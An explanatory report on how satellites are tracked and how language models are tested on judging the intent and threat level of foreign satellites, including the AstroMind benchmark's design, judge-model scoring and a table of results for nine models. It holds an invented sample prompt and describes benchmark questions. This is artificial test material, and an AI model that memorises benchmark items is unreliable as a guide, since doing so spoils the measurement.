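# Language models that rate the threat from foreign satellites: how they work, how they err and how to validate them

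## Why the purpose of a foreign satellite is hard to judge

Space domain awareness is the work of tracking objects in orbit and working out what they are doing and why. Armed forces do it to protect the satellites that carry their communications, imagery and navigation signals, and private companies now do much of the tracking too. Tracking relies mostly on physics, but the purpose behind a manoeuvre has to be judged. This judgement is called intent inference, and it often leads to a threat rating, a label such as low, medium or high for the danger that a satellite poses to another country's space assets. Researchers have begun to test language models, which are AI systems trained on text, on both tasks. Human analysts find these tasks hard, partly because of the limits on what they can see from the ground.

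### How trackers follow a satellite

Trackers rely mainly on radar and telescopes. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes to measure the distance to a satellite. The shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler shift) gives the satellite's speed toward or away from the antenna. Echoes fade quickly with distance, so radar is used mostly for satellites in low Earth orbit, up to about 2,000 kilometres. Telescopes detect the sunlight that a satellite reflects, which shows its direction and brightness but not its distance. They are the main instrument for the geostationary ring, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite circles the Earth once a day and so stays above one spot.

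Software then fits an orbit to many such measurements. Six numbers describe an orbit. The two that matter most here are the inclination, which is the orbit's tilt relative to the equator, and the right ascension of the ascending node, which sets the direction the tilted orbit faces. Satellites that share both values travel in the same plane, and analysts call them coplanar.

The measurements can also give clues to a satellite's condition. In November 2024 the tracking company LeoLabs noticed a change in its Doppler data on Russia's Cosmos 2553 that suggested the satellite was tumbling, a sign that it no longer worked, according to Payload's *Tumbling Russian Sat Highlights Counterspace Threat*. Such conclusions can be wrong. LeoLabs reported that observers had considered another Russian satellite, Resurs-P3, inoperative until it manoeuvred in November 2022.

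The US military publishes orbits in a format called the two-line element set, two lines of numbers that place an object at one moment and let anyone project its path forward. The projection holds only while the satellite coasts. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticised the format in the CSIS panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), comparing it to noting when an aircraft left the airport and assuming that it flew straight on for the next hour. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, added that the weakness mattered less when there were a thousand active satellites, whereas there are now more than 15,000.

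Experts can disagree even about the distance between two satellites. On 29 May 2026 a Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2614, passed the commercial radar satellite ICEYE-X36. Greg Gillinger of the analysis firm Integrity ISR put the gap at 13 kilometres and the software company COMSPOC put it at 43, as Pultarova and Lorimore reported in *Russian Satellites Appear to Be Stalking a Spacecraft Aiding Ukraine* (2026). In October a sister satellite, Cosmos 2612, came much closer. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026), which relied on online monitoring services, gave the distance as 26 metres, while Livingstone's *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026) gave it as a third of a mile, or about 500 metres. The two figures may describe different moments. But public orbital elements are commonly off by a kilometre or so even when a satellite is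 not manoeuvring, so if the 26-metre figure rests on them, it is far more precise than the data allow.

### What a manoeuvre costs

Engineers measure a manoeuvre by how much it changes a satellite's velocity, in metres per second, and call that change delta-v. A satellite carries a fixed supply of propellant, which limits its total delta-v, and once the propellant is gone the satellite can no longer hold its place. Some is routinely used for station-keeping, the small regular burns that cancel outside disturbances such as the pull of the Sun and Moon. In the geostationary ring, station-keeping takes roughly 50 metres per second of delta-v a year.

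Moving a satellite within the ring takes little fuel. The operator raises or lowers the orbit slightly, the satellite falls behind its neighbours or gains on them, and a second burn stops it at the new position. A drift of one degree a day takes a velocity change of about 3 metres per second to start and the same to stop. A patient operator can therefore visit any satellite in the ring for about as much fuel as six weeks of station-keeping.

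Low Earth orbit is another matter, because satellites there travel in many different planes. To turn its orbit through an angle θ, a satellite moving at speed v needs

delta-v = 2v sin(θ/2)

At an altitude of 550 kilometres, orbital speed is about 7.6 kilometres per second, so turning the orbital plane by one degree takes a velocity change of around 130 metres per second. An operator can reduce this by waiting, because the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly swings an orbit around the planet's axis, at a rate that depends on altitude and tilt. The bulge does not change the tilt itself, so the satellite must use its thrusters for that. When several of the Russian satellites fired their thrusters in May 2026 to line up with ICEYE-X36, Gillinger assumed that "you don't do this by accident". Swope treats a shared plane in low orbit as a better warning sign than distance alone, since an ordinary imaging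 or broadband satellite has no reason to be there.

A proximity operation is a deliberate close approach of one satellite to another. Relative speed distinguishes it from a chance encounter. Unrelated satellites in low orbit usually pass each other at several kilometres per second, whereas a satellite conducting a proximity operation matches its target's velocity until the two fly together. The Insider reported a relative speed of zero for Cosmos 2612 and ICEYE-X36. The fuel spent and the matched speed are strong evidence that an approach was deliberate, but much weaker evidence of its purpose.

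### One approach, several purposes

Satellites with different purposes can look alike to a radar until the last stage of an approach, because each has a reason to fly near its target. An inspector has to come close to take sharp pictures, and a servicing craft has to come close to refuel or repair its client. An eavesdropper intercepts the signals that ground stations send up to another satellite. This is easy from a nearby position in the geostationary ring, because the beam from a ground dish has spread to tens of kilometres or more by the time it arrives. A jammer would use much the same position. An attacker has to be near enough to collide with the target, grab it or fire something at it.

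Peaceful and hostile satellites can also use the same equipment. *Rogue Russia Menaces Humanity’s Future in Outer Space*, from CEPA, a think tank on European policy, says, "One country’s space garbage truck could be another’s space weapon." A craft that can catch debris and drag it out of orbit could do the same to a working satellite.

Informed people disagreed about why Cosmos 2612 spent more than two weeks manoeuvring toward ICEYE-X36, a satellite whose Finnish-American operator supplies radar images to Ukraine's military. Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, called the behaviour threatening and "consistent with on-orbit weapons operations", Livingstone reported. General Douglas Schiess, the head of the US Space Force, took it as a message that Russia has a capability, according to Harper's *Space Force chief* (2026). Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close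 to a radar satellite* (2026) reports that the launch analyst Georgy Trishkin thought the aim was to make the target use up its fuel.

Juliana Suess wrote *Checkmate?*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, when four of the Russian satellites had matched the target's orbital plane but had not yet closed in. She judged interference with the target's data to be the most likely purpose. A physical attack would be a step no country had taken before, she reasoned, and intimidation alone seemed too little reason to use so much fuel.

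All of these readings fit the track. Being "consistent with" weapons operations is weak evidence of a weapon, because an inspection would also have fit that description. Trishkin told The Insider that he saw no sign that the Russian satellite had affected its neighbour. There is also little precedent for comparison, as the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell believed this was the first rendezvous in low Earth orbit between two active satellites without one owner's consent.

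### The Luch and Shijian satellites

Russia's Luch satellite, also called Olymp, began moving around the geostationary ring in 2014. Observers saw it drift along the ring, park for a while beside another operator's satellite, then drift on and park beside a different one. A second satellite, Luch 2, followed in 2023.

Observers have to infer what the pair were doing. Pultarova and Lorimore wrote that European authorities think the two satellites may have eavesdropped on commercial and state-owned communications satellites, and might even have tried to jam them. Eavesdropping is a reasonable suspicion, because long stays beside communications satellites suit a listener, while an attacker has little need to linger. But listening doesn't alter a satellite's orbit, and no telescope on the ground can see whether a receiver is operating. Kari Bingen, who directs the aerospace programme at CSIS,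 said only "maybe it's listening, inspecting, who knows". Luch's tour of the ring has since ended, as Samson and Brett (2026) document in *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*.

China's Shijian-21 and Shijian-25 came together repeatedly in the geostationary ring from about June 2025 to the end of the year, apparently for a more benign purpose. Samson told the CSIS panel that one burn used about six years' worth of fuel; at 50 metres per second a year, that would be some 300 metres per second. Observers concluded that one satellite had refuelled the other, which would be a first in that orbit. The large burn fits that conclusion, because an operator who can refuel a satellite has less reason to save fuel. But China never explained what it was doing, and Samson and Brett call the episode a "likely" refuelling experiment.

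The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), however, lists Shijian-21 and Shijian-17 in its 2026 report on space as robotic-arm and grappling satellites, among the means by which China could threaten other countries' spacecraft. This account comes from Karabashian (2026), *DIA’s Challenges to Security in Space 2026*, a summary for a company that sells satellite services. The listing is compatible with a servicing role, because an arm that can hold a satellite steady for refuelling can also seize one without its owner's consent.

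Madeleine Chang, a former visiting fellow at CSIS, studied ten years of Chinese satellites in the geostationary ring and found that 85% stayed in place, Bingen told the panel. The other 15% included some that park and then move on, as Luch did, and others, such as Shijian-23, that keep drifting. Wandering is therefore unusual, but it isn't limited to Russian and Chinese satellites. The US military has flown inspector satellites in the ring for more than a decade, and China has done so since 2018. Russia recently added a suspected inspector, which Ars Technica's *Three's a party* (2026) describes as possibly an attack satellite.

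### Capability, intent and threat

A threat assessment combines a satellite's capability (what it can do) and its owner's intent (what the owner means to do with it) with a judgement of how exposed and valuable the target is. A satellite with a full fuel tank and a robotic arm has the same capability whoever owns it, so calling it a threat requires an assumption about the owner's intent.

Observers on the ground can only partly determine what a satellite is capable of. They can measure how nimbly it manoeuvres and how much delta-v it has spent, and they can estimate its size. Suess points out that they often cannot tell what it carries unless something like a sensor shows on the outside. According to Pultarova and Lorimore, Western analysts know little about the six Russian satellites launched in April 2026 except that each weighs about 600 kilograms. Observers cannot see a satellite's intended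 use at all. "You never know intentions. You’re always guessing, essentially," said Swope, who once worked with the CIA.

Official statements do not settle what a satellite is for. In 2017 Russian officials said that a small satellite, Cosmos 2521, was meant to inspect another Russian satellite. That October another object separated from Cosmos 2521 at 27 metres per second, and a writer in The Space Review thought the speed suggested a projectile.

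The words observers use can also presuppose a satellite's purpose. In 2025 a US Space Force general described five Chinese satellites manoeuvring around one another as "dogfighting". Samson objected that satellites do not chase each other as aircraft do, and that the word implies a wartime purpose which nobody had established. She also complained that much of the public information comes from American tracking companies, which readily discuss Russian and Chinese manoeuvres but not American ones.

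A counterspace weapon is any means of disrupting, damaging or destroying satellites or their services. Samson and Brett sort these weapons into five kinds. Co-orbital weapons are satellites that approach other satellites. Direct-ascent weapons are missiles launched from Earth to hit a satellite. Electronic warfare includes jamming, which drowns out signals, and spoofing, which fakes them. Directed-energy weapons, chiefly lasers, dazzle or damage sensors, and cyberattacks target computers in orbit or on the ground. In actual conflicts, armed forces are using only the non-destructive kinds. Proximity operations are relevant to co-orbital weapons and sometimes to jamming, so an analyst who watches only how satellites move will miss most kinds of counterspace weapon.

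### The public assessments of 2026

US intelligence agencies and armed forces produce the country's official assessments and keep most of them secret. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Challenges to Security in Space*, published on 26 October 2026, is the third in a series of unclassified reports (David, *Space Warfare and New Worries*, 2026). Live events are reported faster. Commercial trackers who supply information to a US military cell flagged the possible rendezvous with ICEYE-X36 on 12 October, and the Space Force's commander at Vandenberg, in California, kept the head of US Space Command informed.

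The DIA judges that China and Russia are developing weapons with effects ranging from jamming to destruction. It reports that Russian satellites have shadowed US national security satellites, one of them coming within about 93 kilometres, and that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. It is more cautious about Chinese directed-energy weapons in orbit, which it thinks China may field by the late 2020s. *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026), a rebuttal in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that last judgement. In it, the military commentator Song Zhongping accuses Washington of using the alleged threats to justify its own build-up. The accusation is self-interested, but the United States acknowledged in September 2026 that it has weapons in orbit.

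The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists "probable" Russian prototypes of orbital anti-satellite weapons, launched in five different years since 2017. It rightly applies "probable" only to what the satellites are. It states without qualification that the latest four went into orbits matching those of US national security satellites, a match that trackers can measure.

Think tanks work from open sources. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that Samson and Brett cover 13 countries, of which the United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals. Their chart grades each country's activity in each kind of weapon with a green circle, a yellow square or a red triangle. Samson called the chart "kind of a gut check" and conceded that one could argue over whether an entry deserved a square or a triangle. Analysts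 could disagree in the same way over whether to rate the threat from a single satellite as low, medium or high.

At a CSIS panel on 22 May, before CSIS had published its own 2026 assessment, Swope said he expected no sharp break with earlier years, only somewhat more of the same activity and somewhat more sophistication. He thought that labels such as "inspector satellite" no longer explain enough. He also acknowledged that analysts include some activity in such reports because it looks concerning, though it may only be technology demonstration. The written record therefore includes more of the manoeuvres that worried somebody than of those that did not. Reports also mostly express uncertainty with words such as "likely", "probable" or "may", without giving numerical probabilities.

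### Why analysts want a language model

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and further training makes it answer written questions. Developers can also give it data and tools, such as a program that calculates orbits. Language models appeal to analysts because tracking data are only part of the evidence. The orbit of Cosmos 2612 showed a deliberate approach that took considerable resources, but much of the reason for alarm came from written evidence of ICEYE's agreements with Ukraine and of a Russian official's warning at the United Nations in October 2022 that commercial satellites of this sort could become targets for retaliation. Somebody has to find such evidence and match it to the right satellite among thousands. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Empower Intelligence Analysis in the Space Domain*, by the Space Force officer Marquay Edmondson,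 argues that AI models could merge different kinds of data as they arrive, and that language models could propose hypotheses for analysts to examine. It also suggests pairing them with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. The paper describes what these systems might do but reports no test results. A model given reports, news and official statements alongside tracking data will also be given accounts of "dogfighting", of a gap of 26 metres, and of many manoeuvres that people wrote up because they looked like weapons tests.

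## How tracking data and reports become a threat rating

A threat rating starts with telescope and radar measurements. Trackers fit an orbit to the measurements, and software checks whether the orbit has changed. A person or a program then puts the result in a form that a language model can read, and adds reports and a question. The model replies with some reasoning and a threat label. Each of these steps leaves out information.

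### An invented case: satellites A and B

In this invented example, satellite A belongs to country X and satellite B to country Y. Both are in the geostationary ring, with B two degrees (about 1,470 kilometres) east of A. Satellite A then lowers its orbit by 10 kilometres.

For a small change to a nearly circular orbit, the cost is roughly

delta-v ≈ v × Δa / 2a

where v is the orbital speed, a is the orbit's radius measured from the centre of the Earth, and Δa is the change in that radius. In the geostationary ring v is about 3,075 metres per second and a is about 42,164 kilometres, so A's move takes about 0.365 metres per second. That is less than three days' worth of station-keeping. A then starts to drift east at about 0.13 degrees, or 94 kilometres, a day. It will reach B's position in 15 or 16 days.

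X may just be relocating A, in which case A drifts past B and stops somewhere beyond it. If A is an inspector, it can photograph B as it passes. The two satellites would differ in speed by only about 1.1 metres per second, so if their orbits line up, A would stay within 50 kilometres of B for about a day. It could also stop nearby for a longer look. If A is meant to jam or grab B, it could start the same way. Until A gets close to B, no one can tell from its track which of the three purposes it has.

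### From measurements to a detected manoeuvre

A fitted orbit doesn't show how widely the measurements behind it scattered, or therefore how accurate it is likely to be. Tracking centres can keep an error estimate with each orbit, but the public two-line element sets don't include one. In *Analysis of the Cosmos 2612*, a study of the Russian satellite's approach to ICEYE-X36, Buitrago Montenegro (2026) therefore estimated the errors by projecting old orbits forward and comparing them with newer ones. For Cosmos 2612, 95% of the projections were accurate to within 0.8 kilometres after one day, about 8 kilometres after five days and 120 kilometres after two weeks. With data of this quality, Buitrago Montenegro could establish that the two satellites very probably came within 0.79 kilometres of each other on 18 October, but not how much closer they got.

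Software detects manoeuvres with the same kind of comparison, projecting the last known orbit forward and comparing the predicted position with the observed one. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the software reports a manoeuvre, as *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) explains. A day after its burn, satellite A would be roughly 94 kilometres east of its predicted position, well beyond ordinary tracking error.

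If the threshold is set too low, the software reports noise as manoeuvres, and if it is set too high, it misses small burns. Buitrago Montenegro used twice the customary value, and the software still flagged 23 events for ICEYE-X36 over about seven months. Most were tiny (the median was 0.03 metres per second) and may have been noise or minor adjustments.

This step also leaves out how a satellite got from one orbit to the next. If the satellite fires its thrusters several times between two published orbits, the software registers a single change, so the calculated delta-v is only a minimum. Cosmos 2612, for example, closed in on ICEYE-X36 and withdrew between 15 and 21 October. Comparing its orbits at the start and end of that week gives a delta-v of 0.03 metres per second, because the burns almost cancelled out. Adding up the changes between all the published orbits gives at least 5.7 metres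 per second. An analyst who received only the smaller figure would conclude that the satellite had barely manoeuvred.

Tracking data may also not show how long a burn lasted. In *Improved Uncooperative Spacecraft Maneuver Detection with Space-based Optical Observations* (2025), researchers had two to five short tracks of the satellite Sentinel-3A after one of its manoeuvres. They could not tell how long the thrusters had fired, so they estimated an equivalent instantaneous push. Often even less data is available. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) collected records of 1,626 past manoeuvres by 19 satellites to check their simulations, and found usable tracking data for only 607.

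At this point, trackers know that A moved and roughly by how much. They cannot learn why by comparing its predicted and observed positions, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AstroMind*. AstroMind is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, on spacecraft behaviour.

### From numbers to a prompt

A language model works on text, so somebody has to describe the orbit in sentences or structured data, meaning labelled fields such as "inclination" and "drift rate". Rounding can hide movement, because a tenth of a degree of longitude in the geostationary ring is about 74 kilometres. If the field has only one decimal place, A could drift for half a day before the number changed. Losing qualifications is worse, and it happens easily when "at least 0.365 metres per second" is recorded as "0.365". A table that lists only the times when a telescope saw something also doesn't show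 which nights were cloudy.

The simulated reports in AstroMind range from official statements to social media rumours, and some contradict each other. In real work, a person or a search program has to choose which reports to include, and the model cannot consider any that are left out. It may also be unable to tell which reports are independent. For example, five news articles can all rely on one company's tracking data but look like five separate sources in a prompt.

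An analyst in country Y might then write the following prompt about satellite A. It has the same four parts as AstroMind's prompts, but the contents are invented.

> Satellite A belongs to country X, which describes it as a communications satellite. Satellite B belongs to country Y and carries military communications. Both are in geostationary orbit, and on 3 March B was 2.0 degrees east of A. According to tracking data, A was at an altitude of 35,786 km on 3 March, with a drift of 0.00 degrees per day. On 4 March it was at 35,776 km and drifting east at 0.13 degrees per day. The estimated delta-v was 0.365 m/s. Country X's space agency says A "will move to a new operating position". A trade magazine reports that the company that built A has also built a satellite with a robotic arm. An anonymous social media user wrote that A is "hunting" B. Is A most likely station-keeping, relocating,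 carrying out an inspection or preparing an attack? Rate the threat to country Y's space assets as low, medium or high, and explain your answer.

Even if every fact in this prompt is accurate, the prompt is a poor basis for a rating. It lists B as A's only neighbour, although A may soon drift past several other satellites. It leaves out how often communications satellites change position, which may matter more than any of the three reports. The analyst also hasn't allowed the answer "too early to tell", which is arguably the right one on 4 March.

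### What "high" leaves undefined

The model's reply usually includes its reasoning, which can help an analyst catch factual errors, such as the wrong direction for a satellite's drift. The reasoning is less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. Grosvenor and colleagues cite an argument by Graepel, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, that a language model produces its written steps by the same word-by-word prediction as its answer. The explanation may therefore be a plausible account written after the fact.

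Reducing the reasoning to a label discards the most information. For example, a model might rate relocation as the most likely explanation, inspection as quite possible and an attack as remote, but a reader who sees only "medium" can't tell which explanations were considered or how likely each one was.

If the model instead answers "high", an officer who receives only that word cannot tell whether the danger is to B itself, the signals that pass through B, or the troops who depend on those signals. The officer also cannot tell when the danger would arise. A cannot reach B for another two weeks, so "high" could describe what may happen then or what X is thought to intend now.

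The probability is missing as well. One analyst might call a 2% chance of losing an irreplaceable satellite "high", while another might reserve the word for events that are more likely than not. They could agree on every fact and probability about satellite A and still rate it differently. AstroMind's sample question on threats also offers the three levels without defining them.

The label also doesn't specify how the officer should respond. Country Y could point more telescopes at A, ask X for an explanation, move B or put its forces on alert. More telescope time costs little and X might never notice it, but X could see an alert as preparation for a fight.

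A better answer would give the probabilities of specific events. With invented numbers, it might read: "There is a 15% chance that A will stop within 50 km of B in the next 30 days, and a less than 1% chance that it will jam or damage B in that time. Observe A daily, and reassess if it fires its thrusters before it has passed B." This takes longer to read than "high", but the officer can act on it, and Y could check a long series of such forecasts against what happened. It is also closer to an early proposal for using AI in this work by Patrick Biltgen of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, who told SpaceNews in January 2023 that an AI model could "cue an analyst or an operator into a range of possibilities".

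### Three designs

Developers can divide the work between the language model and other software in several ways. The simplest is to give one model all the data and reports and ask it for the answer, which is how AstroMind tests models. This approach is flexible, because a new kind of report requires no new software. But the model has to do the orbital arithmetic as well as judge the purpose. If it wrongly calculated that A would reach B in two days, it might rate the threat as high because of that error rather than X's intentions, and someone who saw only the label couldn't tell.

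A tool-calling model uses physics software for the arithmetic. For satellite A, it would use an orbit program to calculate the drift rate, the date of arrival and the closest distance to B, and then interpret the results. The calculations should be right if the model requests the right ones. If it enters the wrong satellite or confuses metres with kilometres, the program will calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. *Satellite Intelligence* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary methods of calling software do not check whether a request respects physical limits.

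In an early test, described in *Integrating LLMs With SatSim for Enhanced Satellite Tracking and Identification*, De Alba, de Lannoy Kobayashi and Cabello connected language models to a program that simulates telescope images. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the system turned plain-language requests into the correct settings about 70% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so that rate is out of date, but the model's request still needs to be compared with what the analyst meant.

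A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further, on labelled examples, to sort cases into fixed classes. In *Intention Recognition of Space Noncooperative Targets Using Large Language Models*, Jing, Sun and colleagues trained one to recognise 23 kinds of intention, including "flyby", "refueling" and "attack", using simulated examples based on expert knowledge. The output is consistent and easy to score. But real attackers may not behave like the simulated ones, which reflect what experts expect. Also, a classifier with no class for relocation would have to put A in another class, perhaps "flyby" or "rendezvous", both of which suggest more interest in B.

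For a case like satellite A, the tool-calling design looks like the best of the three because it leaves the orbital part to physics software, which can solve it exactly. But exact calculations would not settle A's purpose, because in the first two weeks the track is the same whether X is relocating A or preparing an attack. If a model rates those two situations differently, the difference has to come from the reports, the wording of the prompt or the model's training.

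### What is in use, on trial and being bought in 2026

Much of the AI in space domain awareness is machine learning that finds patterns in numbers, not a language model. In a 2024 competition run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the US Air Force, entrants used 2,402 six-month trajectories to build models that recognise patterns in the behaviour of geostationary satellites. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that the training data were mostly simulated and that the models had trouble with real tracking data. *New AI Model Enhances Space Safety By Monitoring Satellites* (Rao, 2026) describes a research model that learns from the light satellites reflect and flags unusual behaviour. Systems like these might detect that A had broken its routine, but they could not read X's announcement of the move.

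OrbitGuard, a service from the American company MSBAI, uses both kinds of AI but doesn't let the language model make the main decisions. Its core is a neural network that learns to predict a satellite's future orbit from its past one. Other models sort manoeuvres into three classes: no manoeuvre, an orbit raised or lowered, and a large change in velocity. Satellite A would fall into the second class, which describes what it did but not why. The language model translates operators' requests and helps them review evidence. Grosvenor and colleagues, who work at MSBAI, write that language models have "no place automating consequential safety decisions".

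MSBAI has a commercial interest in that view, and its own figures only weakly support the claim that its approach is more accurate. In a test on predicting risky close approaches, its system scored 0.628 out of a perfect 1 and a small fine-tuned language model scored 0.622, a difference within the normal variation between training runs. However, MSBAI's results varied less from run to run, and the argument for letting physics software make the final check does not depend on a higher score.

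OrbitGuard is still being tested. SatNow's *MSBAI Secures $1.2 Million DoD Contract to Advance OrbitGuard, Empowering Real-Time SDA* reports an 18-month Pentagon contract, due to start in September 2025, for a prototype that is ready to seek security authorisation. The system already takes in live data on more than 20,000 objects with a delay of about two minutes, but its software for predicting close approaches is only partly finished. The stages that flag unusual objects and project their orbits are running, the one that scores the risk needs more work, and the one that would rank alerts for operators exists only as a design.

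To measure the reliability of each alert, OrbitGuard repeats the detection about 30 times with small changes to the data and shows the operator how often the result held. This is a sensible way to test whether A really moved, but it provides no evidence about whether A is hostile. To teach models about intent, MSBAI simulates encounters in which the purpose of each manoeuvre is known because the simulation assigned it. OrbitGuard can display threat classifications, but the published examples come from synthetic exercises.

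The Pentagon also wants a more ambitious system. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, was seeking proposals for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", as Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. The software would combine video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and issue "actionable, confidence-scored alerts". Some alerts would go to analysts, while others could feed automated processes. Companies had until 24 September to respond, so the system is still a plan. Reading intelligence reports is an obvious job for a language model, but the request is for "AI-based software tools" in general.

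The plan calls for results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. That speed makes sense for missiles, which can arrive within minutes. Country Y would gain little from it, because Y has two weeks to assess satellite A and could use some of that time to ask X what it is doing. The confidence scores also need a definition. A system could be 99% confident that A has moved but have almost no basis for saying why, and a single score in an alert might not show the difference.

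Intelligence agencies already use language models for more general work. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, report that the CIA has used generative AI, which includes language models, to help track Chinese space operations. The CIA also has a tool called Osiris, they write, that summarises public information and answers questions for thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies. The Space Force was slower to start, and in October 2023 it temporarily banned official use of such tools over concerns about sensitive data. Less than 18 months later, one of its leaders said it had "done so much" to explore and expand AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *space domain awareness* coverage.

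No armed force appears to have announced a language model officially meant to rate the threat from foreign satellites, although secret programmes may exist. But any analyst with access to a general question-answering tool could type in the prompt about satellite A and get a rating, whether or not anyone had tested the tool for that purpose.

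## What tests on satellite behaviour have measured

Liu and colleagues built AstroMind to test how well language models can work out why a satellite moved and then rate the threat as low, medium or high, which is almost the same task that country Y's analyst typed into a prompt. In May 2026 they published results for nine models, which scored between 18% and 67% on the threat questions. Other researchers have reported scores above 98% for software that recognises satellites' intentions. The difficulty of the questions and what each test counted as a right answer explain more of this difference than the quality of the models does.

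### How AstroMind builds a question

Liu and colleagues first listed kinds of spacecraft behaviour. They took the main headings from US military doctrine and an international standard for exchanging orbit data, then filled in the list from more than 74 past incidents, including the Luch satellites' close approaches to other satellites. The list has 29 kinds of behaviour in eight categories. Most kinds have five scenarios, and there are 133 scenarios in total.

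For each scenario, a program calculates the orbits, allowing for the Earth's bulge and for air drag. The researchers adjust the result until it agrees with real measurements of a satellite's direction in the sky. They then degrade the data by adding random errors of 1 to 10 arcseconds in direction and 1 to 10 metres in distance, small timing errors, and a bias that imitates the way the atmosphere bends light near the horizon. (At the distance of the geostationary ring, 10 arcseconds is about 1.7 kilometres.) They also leave gaps where clouds or a lack of ground stations would have prevented an observation.

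The researchers also wrote reports for each scenario, which contain enough information to reason from but don't give away the answer.

Nobody outside Russia knows for certain why Cosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36, so nobody can mark a model's explanation right or wrong. But in AstroMind, as in MSBAI's simulated encounters, the researchers chose the correct answer in advance.

Of the 399 questions, 241 require a numerical answer, such as the delta-v of a manoeuvre. Another 66 are about intent, of which 31 offer four possible answers and 35 are open-ended. The remaining 92 are about the threat and are all open-ended.

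The options in the sample question on intent are station-keeping, a phasing manoeuvre (a change of position along the orbit), a rendezvous approach and an anti-satellite attack. The first three mostly describe movements, and only the attack is clearly a purpose. Liu and colleagues designed their 29 kinds of behaviour so that each has its own observable pattern of motion. This makes the answers easier to check but removes much of the difficulty analysts face in practice, where one pattern can have several purposes.

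The sample threat question assigns Target A to "Nation X" and Target B to "Nation Y". It asks what A's inferred intent would "imply for Target B's space asset security", then tells the model to "Rate the threat level (low/medium/high)" and give a technical and strategic analysis. Neutral names stop a model from basing its rating on the reputation of Russia or China. But they also leave out whether X and Y are allies, rivals or at war, which an analyst would want to know at once. A real prompt would usually name the countries, and AstroMind's scores don't show how that would change the ratings.

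The mix of scenarios also differs from the mix of satellite activity in orbit. Of the 133 scenarios, 25 involve what the researchers call non-cooperative activities, such as uninvited close approaches, captures and attacks. Only two involve station-keeping, which is routine. The researchers say they had few unambiguous real examples of station-keeping. A model's accuracy on these scenarios could therefore be quite different from its accuracy on an ordinary week of tracking data.

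### How a judge model marks the answers

Most of the answers are free text, so Liu and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, as the judge. For a numerical question, the judge picks out the number and its unit, and an ordinary program calculates the error. For a threat question, the judge compares the answer with a reference answer and marks the answer 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. "Threat accuracy" is the share of threat answers marked 1.

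This is a stricter and vaguer standard than picking the right label. The judge considers whether the model's explanation agrees with the reference, and the researchers don't specify how much disagreement would fail an answer with the correct label. The lowest scores suggest that the label alone didn't decide the mark. Random guessing among three labels would be right about a third of the time, whatever the reference ratings were, yet Meta's Llama-3 matched the reference on only 18% of the threat questions. It may have failed on its explanations, or often given no clear rating. A threat accuracy of 67% therefore does not mean that a model chose the right label two times out of three.

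The marking also gives no credit for a near miss. If the reference is "high", answers of "medium" and "low" score the same, although "low" would usually be a much more serious mistake.

The reference ratings may also be wrong. The simulation can establish that A was approaching B, but a person has to decide whether that is a medium or a high threat, and people in this field have no agreed way of doing so. Fletcher-Jones (2026), in *Movement as Meaning*, complains that there is no shared vocabulary even for describing how satellites manoeuvre, and proposes adapting one from the study of dance. Without definitions of the three levels, the judge may have marked some ratings wrong that a competent analyst would defend.

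### The scores

The table gives the main results from Liu and colleagues. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. The judge rated the logic of each model's reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Intent accuracy | Threat accuracy | Median error on numerical questions (answers scored, out of 241) | Logic of reasoning |
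|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 25.76% | 26.09% | 100% (115) | 2.61 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 7 | 13.64% | 19.57% | 99.8% (99) | 2.40 |
| Llama-3 | 8 | 19.70% | 18.48% | 99.3% (125) | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 100% (5) | 2.92 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 38.10% | 45.45% | 5.0% (85) | 3.39 |
| GPT-OSS | 20 | 64.62% | 59.09% | 1.0% (136) | 4.40 |
| Gemma-3 | 27 | 56.92% | 46.74% | 85% (135) | 3.73 |
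| Qwen3 | 32 | 67.74% | 49.38% | 0.5% (111) | 4.12 |
| QwQ | 32 | 56.25% | 66.67% | 0.0% (60) | 3.73 |

Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) scored highest for intent, and QwQ scored highest for threat. The judge gave GPT-OSS the best marks for reasoning, in logic, physics and completeness.

Among the nine models, those with the weakest explanations also had low accuracy, but better explanations didn't go with higher accuracy at the top of the table. QwQ matched the most threat references, though the judge thought its explanations only fairly good. The reasoning marks are also averages over all 399 questions, 60% of which are numerical, so GPT-OSS may have earned its lead mainly by explaining calculations well. Averages for whole models also don't show whether one model's better-argued answers are right more often than its worse-argued ones, which an officer who uses a single model needs to know.

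The numerical results measure error relative to the true value:

relative error = |estimate − true value| / |true value|

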